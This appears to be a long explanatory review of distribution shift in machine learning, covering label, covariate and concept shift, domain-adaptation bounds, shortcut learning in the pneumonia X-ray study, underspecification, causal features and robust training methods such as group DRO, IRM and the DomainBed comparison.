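After submitting the paper, Lipton and colleagues learned that an epidemiology paper from 1966 contained a forerunner of their method.

The model can be biased or uncalibrated, but its predictions must distinguish between the answers, and the training data must contain every answer that occurs in the new setting. Chance variation also affects the estimate more when the model is weak. With 1,000 unlabelled patients, the test above estimates the prevalence to within about 2.7 points. A test with 55% sensitivity and specificity would estimate it only to within about 31 points, because the calculation divides by 0.1 instead of 0.8.

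The method also depends on the label shift assumption being correct. At hospitals with more sepsis, the patients without sepsis also seemed to be sicker, which would make false alarms more common. If the test had a specificity of 80% at the new clinic, 23.5% of results would be positive. The calculation would then give a prevalence of 17% instead of the true 5%, and the clinic couldn't detect the error from the unlabelled data.

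The same unlabelled data can fit either label shift or covariate shift. Suppose the only test for a disease is whether a patient coughs, and the share of patients who cough rises from 14% to 50%. If the disease has spread and its symptoms are unchanged, this is label shift. Half of all patients are now ill, including 90% of those who cough. If the clinic has instead started to accept more people who cough, this is covariate shift. A patient who coughs still has a 32% chance of being ill, and about 16% of all patients are ill.

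To choose between the two assumptions, a developer has to know something about why the data changed. Lipton and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that assuming covariate shift suits tasks that predict an effect from its causes, while assuming label shift suits tasks that infer a cause from its effects, such as diagnosing a disease from its symptoms.

### Why unlabelled inputs can't reveal a concept shift

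*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) argues that no monitor can detect a change in P(y|x) without labels if P(x) stays exactly the same. If the distribution of the inputs hasn't changed, neither has the distribution of any statistic computed from them, even if the correct answers have changed. This includes the model's predictions and stated confidence, because the model computes both from the inputs.

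In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor they had built to detect data shift for models that make predictions from tables. They first swapped the correct answers around in ten datasets without altering the inputs, which lowered the models' accuracy by 52 to 98 percentage points. On nine of the ten, the monitor's AUROC for telling shifted from unshifted data stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift. On the tenth, their sampling had slightly changed the inputs, and the monitor detected that change. When they instead changed the proportions of the answers, which also alters the mix of inputs, the monitor reached an AUROC of at least 0.92 on seven datasets.

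In real concept shifts, the inputs usually change too. People in Puerto Rico differ from Californians in their recorded characteristics as well as in their chances of a high income, so a monitor could detect the move. But to correct the model, a developer would need to know how the answers had changed, and the new inputs wouldn't show that.

### A bound on the error in the new setting

Real data rarely satisfy covariate or label shift exactly. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, assume neither, and allow both the inputs and the answers to change. For tasks with two possible answers they prove that every rule h in a set of candidate rules satisfies

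R(h, Q) ≤ R(h, P) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ.

R(h, P) is the error in the old setting, which an ordinary test estimates.

The distance d(P, Q) measures how much the rate of disagreement between two candidate rules can differ between the old inputs and the new ones. If two spam filters disagree about 1% of the old users' e-mails but 12% of a new user's, the gap is 11 points. The largest such gap across all pairs of candidates is ½ d(P, Q). A change in the inputs that affects no candidate's answers does not increase the distance. Developers can estimate the distance from unlabelled data.

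The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single candidate model achieves across the two settings. That candidate is called the best joint model. λ is small if users broadly agree about what counts as spam. If a new user wants to block newsletters that everyone else wants to read, no single filter suits everyone and λ is large.

The proof is short. Call the best joint model h*. In the new setting, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½ d(P, Q) more often in the new setting than in the old one, and in the old setting they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. So

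R(h, Q) ≤ R(h*, Q) + ½ d(P, Q) + R(h, P) + R(h*, P),

and the two errors of h* add up to λ.

If a filter has an error of 5% on old mail, half the distance is 11 points and λ is 3%, its error on the new user's mail is at most 19%. The actual error might be much lower, and in practice the limit is often too loose to be useful. A developer who estimates the distance from samples also has to add a term for sampling error, which grows with the flexibility of the candidate rules. For a fairly simple set of rules (with a VC dimension, the standard measure of flexibility, of 100) and 100,000 unlabelled e-mails from each setting, that term alone is about 63 points. With ten million e-mails from each, it is about 7 points.

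### What no method can guarantee

Developers can't estimate λ without correct answers from the new setting. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that if λ may be large, no algorithm can guarantee success from labelled old cases and unlabelled new ones, even if covariate shift holds and the old and new inputs look almost the same.

Their example is a row of evenly spaced points. The odd-numbered points are the training cases, all with the answer "no", and the even-numbered points are the new cases. With enough points, every stretch of the row contains nearly the same share of the training cases as of the new cases, so the distance between the two sets is tiny. Covariate shift holds because no point is in both sets, so no answer can have changed. But the new answers could be all "no" or all "yes", and the learner gets the same data either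 way. Whatever rule it produces, its error rates under these two possibilities add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time under one of them.

The training data in this example contain none of the new points, but Ben-David and colleagues argue that giving those points a very small probability in training would change nothing important. They add that in realistic tasks the same input is unlikely to appear in both samples, since hardly any two e-mails, for example, are identical. To get from old cases to new ones, a learner has to assume that similar inputs have similar answers, and covariate shift doesn't include that assumption.

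A second theorem shows that covariate shift is also not enough when one rule works well in both settings (a small λ) but the inputs are far apart. A small distance between the inputs and a small λ are enough together, and then simply training on the old data works.

Ben-David and colleagues also show that reweighting can do harm. Suppose people's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the correct answer is "yes" below 85, "no" from 85 to 95 and "yes" above 95. The model can only choose a cutoff and answer "yes" below it. The best cutoff is 85, which is wrong only for the top 5%. In the new setting, everyone scores above 95. Reweighting moves the cutoff to 100, so the model answers "yes" for everyone. This cuts the error from 100% to zero if "yes" is still correct, but raises it from zero to 100% if a concept shift has made the correct answer "no". The unlabelled data are identical in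 both cases, so they can't be used to tell which one applies.

These are worst-case results, and Ben-David and colleagues accept that adapting a model to new data works in practice. Labels from the new setting also help. In the example with the row of points, one labelled new case would be enough to tell "all yes" from "all no".

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) redefines concept shift to avoid a problem with inputs that never occur in the old setting. For these inputs, P(y|x) has no definite value in the old setting, so nobody can say how much it has changed. The paper also derives a more general error bound, with terms that researchers can estimate from samples. Estimating the concept shift term still requires labels from the new setting, because researchers can't detect a pure concept shift from unlabelled inputs.

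### Which kind of shift dominates in real tables?

Using tables of census, taxi and road accident records, Liu and colleagues examined 169 cases in which a model's accuracy fell by more than 8 points when it was applied to a different place or year. To find the cause of each fall, they used a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). The method reweights the old and new data to the same mix of inputs, mostly ones common in both. Any difference in error that remains must come from a change in P(y|x), and the rest of the fall comes from a change in P(x).

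In 87% of the moves, changes in P(y|x) caused more than half of the fall, although the paper's introduction puts the figure at 80%. The researchers picked out six natural shifts to show the variety, and added the artificial age shift:

| What the model predicts | Change of setting | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to P(y\|x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
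| Income over $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Change of address | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Road accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income over $50,000 | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

The shares due to P(y|x) probably overstate how much of the fall in performance can't be corrected without new labels, because the method doesn't separate label shift from other changes in P(y|x). If high incomes are simply rarer in Puerto Rico, adjusting the class prior might recover some of the loss.

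*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, August 2025), an expanded version of the study, covers eight datasets and 172 pairs of settings. Changes in P(y|x) were again the most common kind, but most machine learning research has concentrated on covariate shift.

Liu and colleagues suspect that concept shift, a change in P(y|x), is common in tables because tables leave out relevant information. A census record doesn't include the local economic and political conditions that affect a person's income. If it did, some of the apparent concept shift would become covariate shift. A photograph usually contains most of what a person needs to name the object in it. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) gives the same explanation for why concept shift is common in tables and covariate shift is common in computer vision.

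The kind of shift also affects whether the model that does best on the old data also does best on the new data, as happened with ImageNet. Liu and colleagues compared 22 methods, each with many settings. For the artificial age shift, accuracy on the old data explained 84% of the variation in accuracy on the new data. For the move to Puerto Rico it explained 19%, and for road accidents in Oregon 4%.

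When P(y|x) has changed, developers can record a missing variable or collect answers in the new setting. They may not need answers from everyone. The relation between people's characteristics and their income differed most between California and Puerto Rico among graduates in business and education jobs, so Liu and colleagues suggest concentrating data collection on groups like these.

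## Why do models learn patterns that stop working?

Training selects a rule with a low average loss on the training data. Any pattern that helps predict the answer lowers that loss, so training doesn't favor patterns that hold everywhere over ones that exist only because of how someone collected the data.

### Cows on grass

Suppose a model has to tell cows from camels in photographs, with equal numbers of each, and can use the animal's shape and the background. Shape gives the right answer 85% of the time in any set of photographs, because some pictures are blurry. The background gives the right answer 95% of the time in the training photographs, where cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. A rule that uses only the background has a training error of 5%, compared with 15% for one that uses only shape, so training favours the background.

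Using both features doesn't help. If the two make their mistakes independently, the best rule weights each feature by the logarithm of its odds of being right:

shape: ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73

background: ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94

Because the background has more weight than the shape, the best possible rule for the training distribution always gives the answer that the background indicates, even when the two disagree. Shape affects only the model's stated probability, which is 99% when they agree and 77% when they don't.

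Now a desert farm starts using the model. Its cows mostly stand on sand and its camels in a watered paddock, so the background indicates the correct animal only 10% of the time. The model's accuracy falls from 95% to 10%, while a rule based on shape would still be right 85% of the time. The model is also poorly calibrated on these photographs. Background and shape now indicate different animals in 78% of them, and in those the model gives its answer a probability of 77% but is right only 2% of the time.

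Testing on photographs from the original source would not reveal the model's reliance on the background, because the background predicts the correct label in 95% of those too. Training would favour shape only if the background's accuracy in the training data were below 85%, which would require about 12% of the photographs to come from the farm.

### The pneumonia X-rays

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar problem in medicine. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 1.2% at NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana.

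The high pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai had two likely causes. Most of its X-rays came from portable scanners, which staff use for patients too unstable to go to the radiology department. The software that labelled its X-rays from radiologists' reports counted a case as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

The researchers trained neural networks, models made of layers of simple units with adjustable weights, on X-rays from NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both. These are the AUROCs on patients the networks had not seen:

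| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Networks trained on X-rays from either NIH or Mount Sinai did worse on X-rays from the other hospital. The smaller drops in performance on X-rays from Indiana could be due to chance, because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia.

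The network trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 within the two hospitals. AUROC measures how often a model ranks a patient with pneumonia above one without it. In nearly three quarters of these pairs in the pooled test set, the patient with pneumonia was from Mount Sinai and the other was from NIH, so anyone who knew the hospitals could order those pairs correctly without looking at the lungs. Zech and colleagues tested a rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, and it had an AUROC of 0.861.

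A network trained to identify the hospital from the image was right on 99.95% of the NIH X-rays, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Cropping out the token wouldn't have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Even within Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 images. The wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and their pneumonia rates were 41.1% and 32.8% respectively.

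To test whether the pneumonia networks used the hospital as a clue, the researchers built five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases that came from each hospital varied. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the AUROC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUROC was 0.899 on new patients from the two hospitals but 0.641 in Indiana.

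The rise to 0.899 is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a clue, since the uneven rates were the main difference between the groups. The fall in Indiana is less certain because it is based on only 39 cases. In the main experiment, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUROC of the three in Indiana, so there's no sign that pooling the data made it worse at new hospitals. Much of its apparent fall, from 0.931 to 0.815, therefore probably comes from an inflated score on the pooled test set.

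External validation can also miss a misleading clue that is present everywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network could learn to detect the tube and do well at every hospital that treats patients this way, but be no help with patients who haven't been treated yet.

### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that many seemingly separate failures have this same cause. They call a rule a shortcut if it does well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically, where the intended solution would still work.

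Researchers demonstrated this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers changed the positions, it did no better than guessing. The training data fitted at least three rules, based on shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). A person would assume that shape was the intended rule, but nothing in the data indicated that.

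Which rule a network learns also depends on its design. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole picture, could not have used the shortcut based on position. But convolutional networks trained on ordinary photographs rely heavily on another shortcut, texture, and may label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. The language model BERT scored above chance on a test of reasoning about arguments by detecting words such as "not". Collecting more data from the same source seldom helps, because the new data usually contain the same shortcuts.

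This account is more useful for describing failures than for predicting them. Whether a rule is a shortcut depends on what the developers intended, and they usually discover that a model has learned a shortcut only when they test it on different data. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks learn whatever is easiest for them, but what is easiest depends on the combination of network design, data and training procedure.

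### Simplicity bias

Developers usually train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the loss. Earlier researchers had suggested that this procedure tends to find simple rules, and that this is why networks do well on new data. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues argue that the same tendency makes networks fragile.

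One measure of a feature's simplicity is how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two answers using that feature alone. If one answer always has low values and the other high values, one piece is enough. If the answers alternate in bands along the scale, the boundary needs several pieces, so the feature is more complex.

In one experiment, each image combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph. One class paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck. Four standard network designs reached 100% accuracy. Shuffling the photographs between images did not change their accuracy, but shuffling the digits reduced it to the level of random guessing. The networks had learned nothing useful from the photographs, even though one of the designs reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

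In the cow example, the background was the better predictor in training. In another experiment, networks relied on a simple feature even though more complex ones predicted better. The simple feature could predict at most 95% of answers, while each of many complex features could predict all of them. The networks used only the simple feature and got about 95% of new cases right. When the researchers removed it, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the complex features and reached 100%. If real photographs work the same way, a network might rely on the background even where shape is more reliable.

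Shah and colleagues also prove that a network with one hidden layer (one layer of units between input and output) relies almost entirely on the simple feature in a stylised version of their data. They only conjecture that the bias is this extreme in datasets they did not design. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier evidence came from partly artificial data because there is no generally accepted definition of a "feature" in a natural photograph. They define the bias rigorously and show that networks with one hidden layer have it, though these are far simpler than the networks in use.

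The bias may also do harm when there is no obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a model can do worse on one group than another just because the first group's cases are more complex for the model, even if the training data contain the same number of cases from each group.

### Underspecification

In the cow example, the rule that best fits the training data is wrong for the farm. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this a structural failure and cites a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. If all failures were structural, two models trained the same way should have the same faults.

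D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on the ordinary test but behave differently elsewhere. Developers can't use that test to distinguish these models, so chance details of training determine which one they get.

Data from the first weeks of an epidemic can fit two very different forecasts equally well. In a standard model, infections at first grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the number of people each patient infects per day and D is the number of days a patient stays infectious. The rate is 0.2, or about 20% a day, both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. But at the peak, 30% of the population are infected in the first case and fewer than 5% in the second.

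The researchers then looked for the same problem in practical systems. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random numbers used in training. All 50 scored close to 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a copy's score on the ordinary test was a poor predictor of its score on these.

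They found similar differences in medical models. Ten versions of a model for diabetic eye disease had nearly the same AUROC on the ordinary test, but their scores varied more on pictures from a camera type missing from the training data. Two of them had similar calibration for every familiar camera but not for the new one. The researchers also built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from DNA, each using a different selection from nearly interchangeable genetic variants. All did about equally well on British people, but their accuracy on that group was almost unrelated to their accuracy on people of other backgrounds (a rank correlation of 0.135).

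This helps to explain why the ten identically trained tumour models in *WILDS* varied so much at the fifth hospital, but it doesn't explain most of the average fall in accuracy. Accuracy on the pixelated pictures averaged 19.7%, 56 points below the ordinary score, with a standard deviation of only 2.4 points. On ObjectNet, the set of household objects in unusual positions, the copies averaged 25.9% with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. Picking the best of the 50 copies would have recovered very little of either loss. However, D'Amour and colleagues note that changing the random numbers produces only some of the models that would pass the ordinary test, so a much better one could exist that none of the 50 runs produced.

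### Do causal relations transfer better?

Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) argue in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* that the patterns that keep working in new settings are causal. To tell whether a pattern is causal, they consider what happens after an intervention, which is a change made to one part of a system from outside. Open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them doesn't stop the rain. Similarly, European countries with more storks have higher birth rates, but bringing in storks would not raise the birth rate.

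They illustrate the link to data shift with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Altitude affects temperature, so the joint distribution splits naturally into

P(altitude, temperature) = P(altitude) · P(temperature | altitude).

The two countries have weather stations at different altitudes, so P(altitude) differs between them. P(temperature | altitude) describes how altitude affects temperature, and should be nearly the same in both. A model that learns to predict temperature from altitude in one country should therefore still work in the other. In the opposite split, P(temperature) · P(altitude | temperature), neither factor is stable.

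More generally, the researchers assume that each variable depends on its direct causes through its own mechanism, and that changing one mechanism doesn't change the others. Most data shifts would then change only a few mechanisms. *Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models* (2011) had already applied a similar assumption to covariate shift and related problems.

The theory gives a guarantee, which Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, set out before testing it. Suppose the inputs include every direct cause of the answer, and the mechanism that produces the answer never changes. Let Q range over all the distributions that interventions on the inputs could produce. Then the rule based on the direct causes is the one that minimises

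max over Q of R(h, Q).

It has the lowest error in the worst case. In a milder shift, another rule may do much better.

In practice, developers often don't know the causes. Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge that most research on causality starts with the causal variables already given, whereas a photograph is a grid of pixels. Diagnosis also requires inferring a cause from its effects. Pneumonia causes the shadows on an X-ray, so a model that could use only the causes of pneumonia couldn't use the X-ray at all. The theory still applies in reverse, because the way a disease produces its symptoms may be stable, which is the label shift assumption.

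*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) presents a theorem that a model can be guaranteed to perform well across all settings only if it encodes causal structure. The proof assumes that any feature with an unchanging relation to the answer must be a cause of it. But a symptom can have a stable relation to a disease without causing it, so the theorem doesn't show that models must avoid non-causal features.

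Nastl and Hardt compared causal and non-causal features in 16 prediction tasks using tabular data on health, work, education and politics. For each task, they used existing research to pick out the features that almost certainly affect the outcome, plus a wider set that arguably do. For diabetes, the first set had 4 of the 25 features: education, past smoking, sex and marital status. They classed other features, including high blood pressure and high cholesterol, as effects of diabetes.

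In all 16 tasks, the best models using every feature were more accurate than the best ones using only causal features, in both the original setting and the new one. Their accuracy also dropped no more between settings than that of the causal models. Adding effects of the answer to the causal features improved accuracy in the new setting, and training methods based on causality did no better than ordinary ones. Nastl and Hardt say that this doesn't refute the theory, because tables like these probably don't meet its assumptions. They conclude that supporters of causal methods need to find real datasets where the methods work.

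Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks with the largest differences. Many of the features classed as causal had changed in their relation to the answer, including race and place of birth in the income data. Many of those classed as non-causal had barely changed, so it isn't surprising that they helped. Either the classification was wrong or the tables left out other influences.

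They also simulated a case where the causal feature does better. The answer is

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + random noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a set of features they call non-causal, and s is 1 in training. If s stays at 1 in use, a model with all the features does better. If s changes to −1, so that the relation with r reverses, a model that uses only x does better.

A short calculation gives the point where the advantage switches. Suppose all the features are independent with an average of zero and a variance of 1, the noise also has a variance of 1, and B is the sum of the squares of the numbers in b. In use, the average squared error is

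1 + (1 − s)²·B with all the features, and 1 + s²·B with x alone.

The model with all the features is better as long as s is above ½, so the relation between r and y can lose up to half its strength before leaving r out becomes the better choice. The simulation doesn't show that causal relations are the stable ones, because r helps to produce y in the equation just as x does, and the researchers chose which relation would change.

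*When Shifts Happen* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference) argues that non-causal features often help because a hidden variable affects both the inputs and the answer and is distributed differently in each setting. This fits the view of Liu and colleagues that census tables leave out the local conditions that affect people's incomes. A person's rent, for example, has no effect on their income but may still carry information about those conditions.

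In their experiments, boosted decision trees, a standard method for data in tables, fell from 85.2% accuracy to 77.0% in new settings when they used every feature, and from 81.2% to 69.9% when they used only causal ones. A neural network, however, did slightly better in new settings with only the arguably causal features (73.8%) than with every feature (73.3%). A feature that stands in for a hidden variable, as rent can for income, is useful only while the two stay linked, and rents can change when incomes don't.

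## Can better training or larger models close the gap under data shift?

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a model can fail on a small part of the data with little effect on its score. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing what training minimises and by training larger models on far more data.

### Minimising the loss of the worst group

In the example of the cows and camels, the training photographs fall into four groups, one for each combination of animal and background. The rule that used only the background was right 95% of the time in training, but its error was 0% in two of the groups and 100% in the other two, cows on sand and camels on grass. A rule based on shape has an error of 15% in all four.

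Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, looks for the rule with the lowest error in its worst group:

min over h of [ max over g of R(h, P_g) ],

where P_g is the distribution of cases in group g. The worst-group error is 100% for the background rule and 15% for the shape rule, so group DRO selects shape. This also protects against any new mix of the same four groups, because the average error over a mix can't exceed the error in its worst group. With importance weighting, by contrast, the developer has to know or estimate the new mix in advance.

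*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) trains a network this way by keeping a weight for each group. At each step, the procedure takes an example from one group and computes its loss, ℓ. It multiplies that group's weight by exp(η·ℓ), where η is a small step size, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. It then changes the network to reduce the loss on that example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight. Groups with a high loss therefore gain influence until their loss falls. Suppose four groups start with a weight of 0.25 each, the step size is 0.1, and a photograph of a cow on sand has a loss of 2. The weight of that photograph's group rises to about 0.29, and the others fall to about 0.24.

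The researchers tried this on three tasks with a known shortcut. The first was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. The second was to tell blond hair from dark in celebrity photographs, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures showed blond men. The third was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and pairs containing words such as "never" were usually contradictions.

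At first, group DRO made almost no difference on two of the three tasks. Large networks can memorise their training data, and once the training loss is close to zero in every group, group DRO has almost nothing left to reduce in the worst one. On new celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with both group DRO and ordinary training. Group DRO only helped once the researchers kept the network from memorising, either by penalising large weights far more than usual or by stopping training early. With the heavier penalty, worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% under group DRO. It fell to 37.8% under ordinary training, because a network that can't fit every example gets the lowest average loss by getting the rare ones wrong.

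The table gives accuracy in the worst group, with average accuracy in brackets, after the researchers had tuned each method. "Equal sampling" is ordinary training that draws equally often from every group.

| Task | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| Hair colour | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
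| Sentence pairs | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

Equal sampling, which is much simpler, also gives most of the gain on the two image tasks. On the sentence pairs, only group DRO helped.

All these gains depend on knowing the shortcut beforehand. Developers have to label every training example with its group, and a hospital that hasn't noticed the metal tokens on its X-rays can't group the images by token. A related method needs no groups and guards against every distribution within a chosen distance of the training distribution. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound on this method's error after the data shifts. As the chosen distance grows, one term of the bound falls because the method covers more of the possible shifts, while another rises because the model becomes more conservative. To balance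 the two terms, a developer needs some idea of how large the shift will be.

### Looking for a rule that is best everywhere

Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, needs training data from several known environments, such as different countries or hospitals, but doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019, *Invariant Risk Minimization*). If cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, the best way to use the background differs between the two countries, but the best way to use the animal's shape should be the same.

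They split the model into a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into an answer. With R_e for the risk in environment e, the goal is

min over Φ and w of Σ R_e(w∘Φ), where w must be the best classifier on top of Φ in every environment.

This is hard to solve, because each environment's condition is an optimisation problem of its own. The practical version replaces the conditions with a penalty:

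min over Φ of Σ [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ].

Φ makes the whole prediction, w is a number that multiplies it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the predictions suit an environment as well as they can, scaling them all slightly up or down won't reduce the loss there, so the slope is zero.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on coloured handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then switched a random 25% of the labels, so a rule based on shape can be right at most 75% of the time. They coloured each digit red or green so that the colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test.

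A short calculation shows why the penalty works against colour. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, and a model predicts c for red and −c for green, with each prediction multiplied by a scale factor w. If m is the average product of colour and label, counting red as +1 and green as −1, the average squared error is w²c² − 2wcm + 1, and its slope at w = 1 is 2c(c − m). In the two training environments m is 0.6 and 0.8, so only c = 0, which ignores colour, makes both slopes zero. For shape, m is 0.5 in both environments, so c = 0.5 also makes both slopes zero.

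Group DRO would not have solved this problem if the two environments had been its groups, because a rule based on colour has a worst error of 20%, lower than the 25% for a rule based on shape.

Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test, where a network given only grey digits did slightly better, at 73.0%.

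The theory behind IRM is weaker than this result suggests. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that IRM finds a rule that holds in every environment, but their proof covers only linear models and requires more training environments as the representation gets larger. They tried and failed to extend it to nonlinear models, which include neural networks. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) quotes a 2021 theoretical study's conclusion that IRM and its alternatives "fundamentally do not improve over standard ERM", where ERM means ordinary training.

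### Ordinary training is hard to beat

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that many special methods looked good because of weak comparisons. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced their test, DomainBed, built from seven image datasets. Each dataset has several domains, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They hid one domain at a time, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one. They compared ordinary training with eight special methods, giving each the same networks and the same number of tuning attempts. They repeated everything three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

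When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned each method on data held back from the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0%, IRM 66.0% and group DRO 65.5%. The best method, which makes the features of different domains statistically similar, reached 67.2%. Ordinary training also beat the best earlier published results on four of the datasets. They attribute this to a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped and recoloured copies of the pictures. They accept that rival methods might gain from the same improvements.

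Group DRO's result in DomainBed doesn't contradict the gains that Sagawa and colleagues measured. They grouped examples by the combination of answer and known shortcut, while DomainBed's groups were whole domains. Three quarters of group DRO's deficit in DomainBed also came from a single dataset.

IRM's results on the coloured digits depended on how the researchers chose its settings, such as λ. With settings chosen on the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%, averaged over hiding each colour scheme in turn. With settings chosen on labelled data from the hidden domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. So IRM can find a better rule, but a developer without data from the new setting cannot recognise it, because the colour rule scores higher on the training domains and ordinary validation would select that rule instead. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude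 that a method is incomplete without a procedure for choosing its settings.

Later comparisons mostly give similar results. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* also quotes a 2025 study in which better-tuned ordinary training beat all recent methods on DomainBed. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) reports that the advantage of several special methods nearly disappears or becomes negative when the network is already strong from earlier training. However, the paper promotes a rival method that it says still helps.

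Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, compared ordinary training with eight newer methods for data that combine, for example, video and sound. They describe the gains as marginal, but the gains varied by task. The best method beat ordinary training by one point on judging sentiment (66.6% against 65.6%), five points on recognising actions in unfamiliar kitchens from video, sound and motion (68.1% against 63.0%), and eight points on diagnosing faults in motors under new operating conditions (78.2% against 69.9%).

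They also trained networks directly on data from the new setting, which gave 74.5% for the kitchens and 99.9% for the motors. The best special method therefore recovered 44% of the possible gain in the kitchens and 28% on the motors. But a developer would have had to pick the right method, and the one that did best in the kitchens with only video and sound came last on the motors, below ordinary training.

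### Accuracy on the line

When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test, models' accuracy on the new pictures rose in a straight line with their accuracy on the old ones. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found equally regular trends for other data shifts, including satellite images and the wildlife photographs in *WILDS*. The same line fitted models of different designs, trained for different lengths of time on different amounts of data. *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Miller, 2022) reports that the full study covered more than 100,000 models and 60 data shifts.

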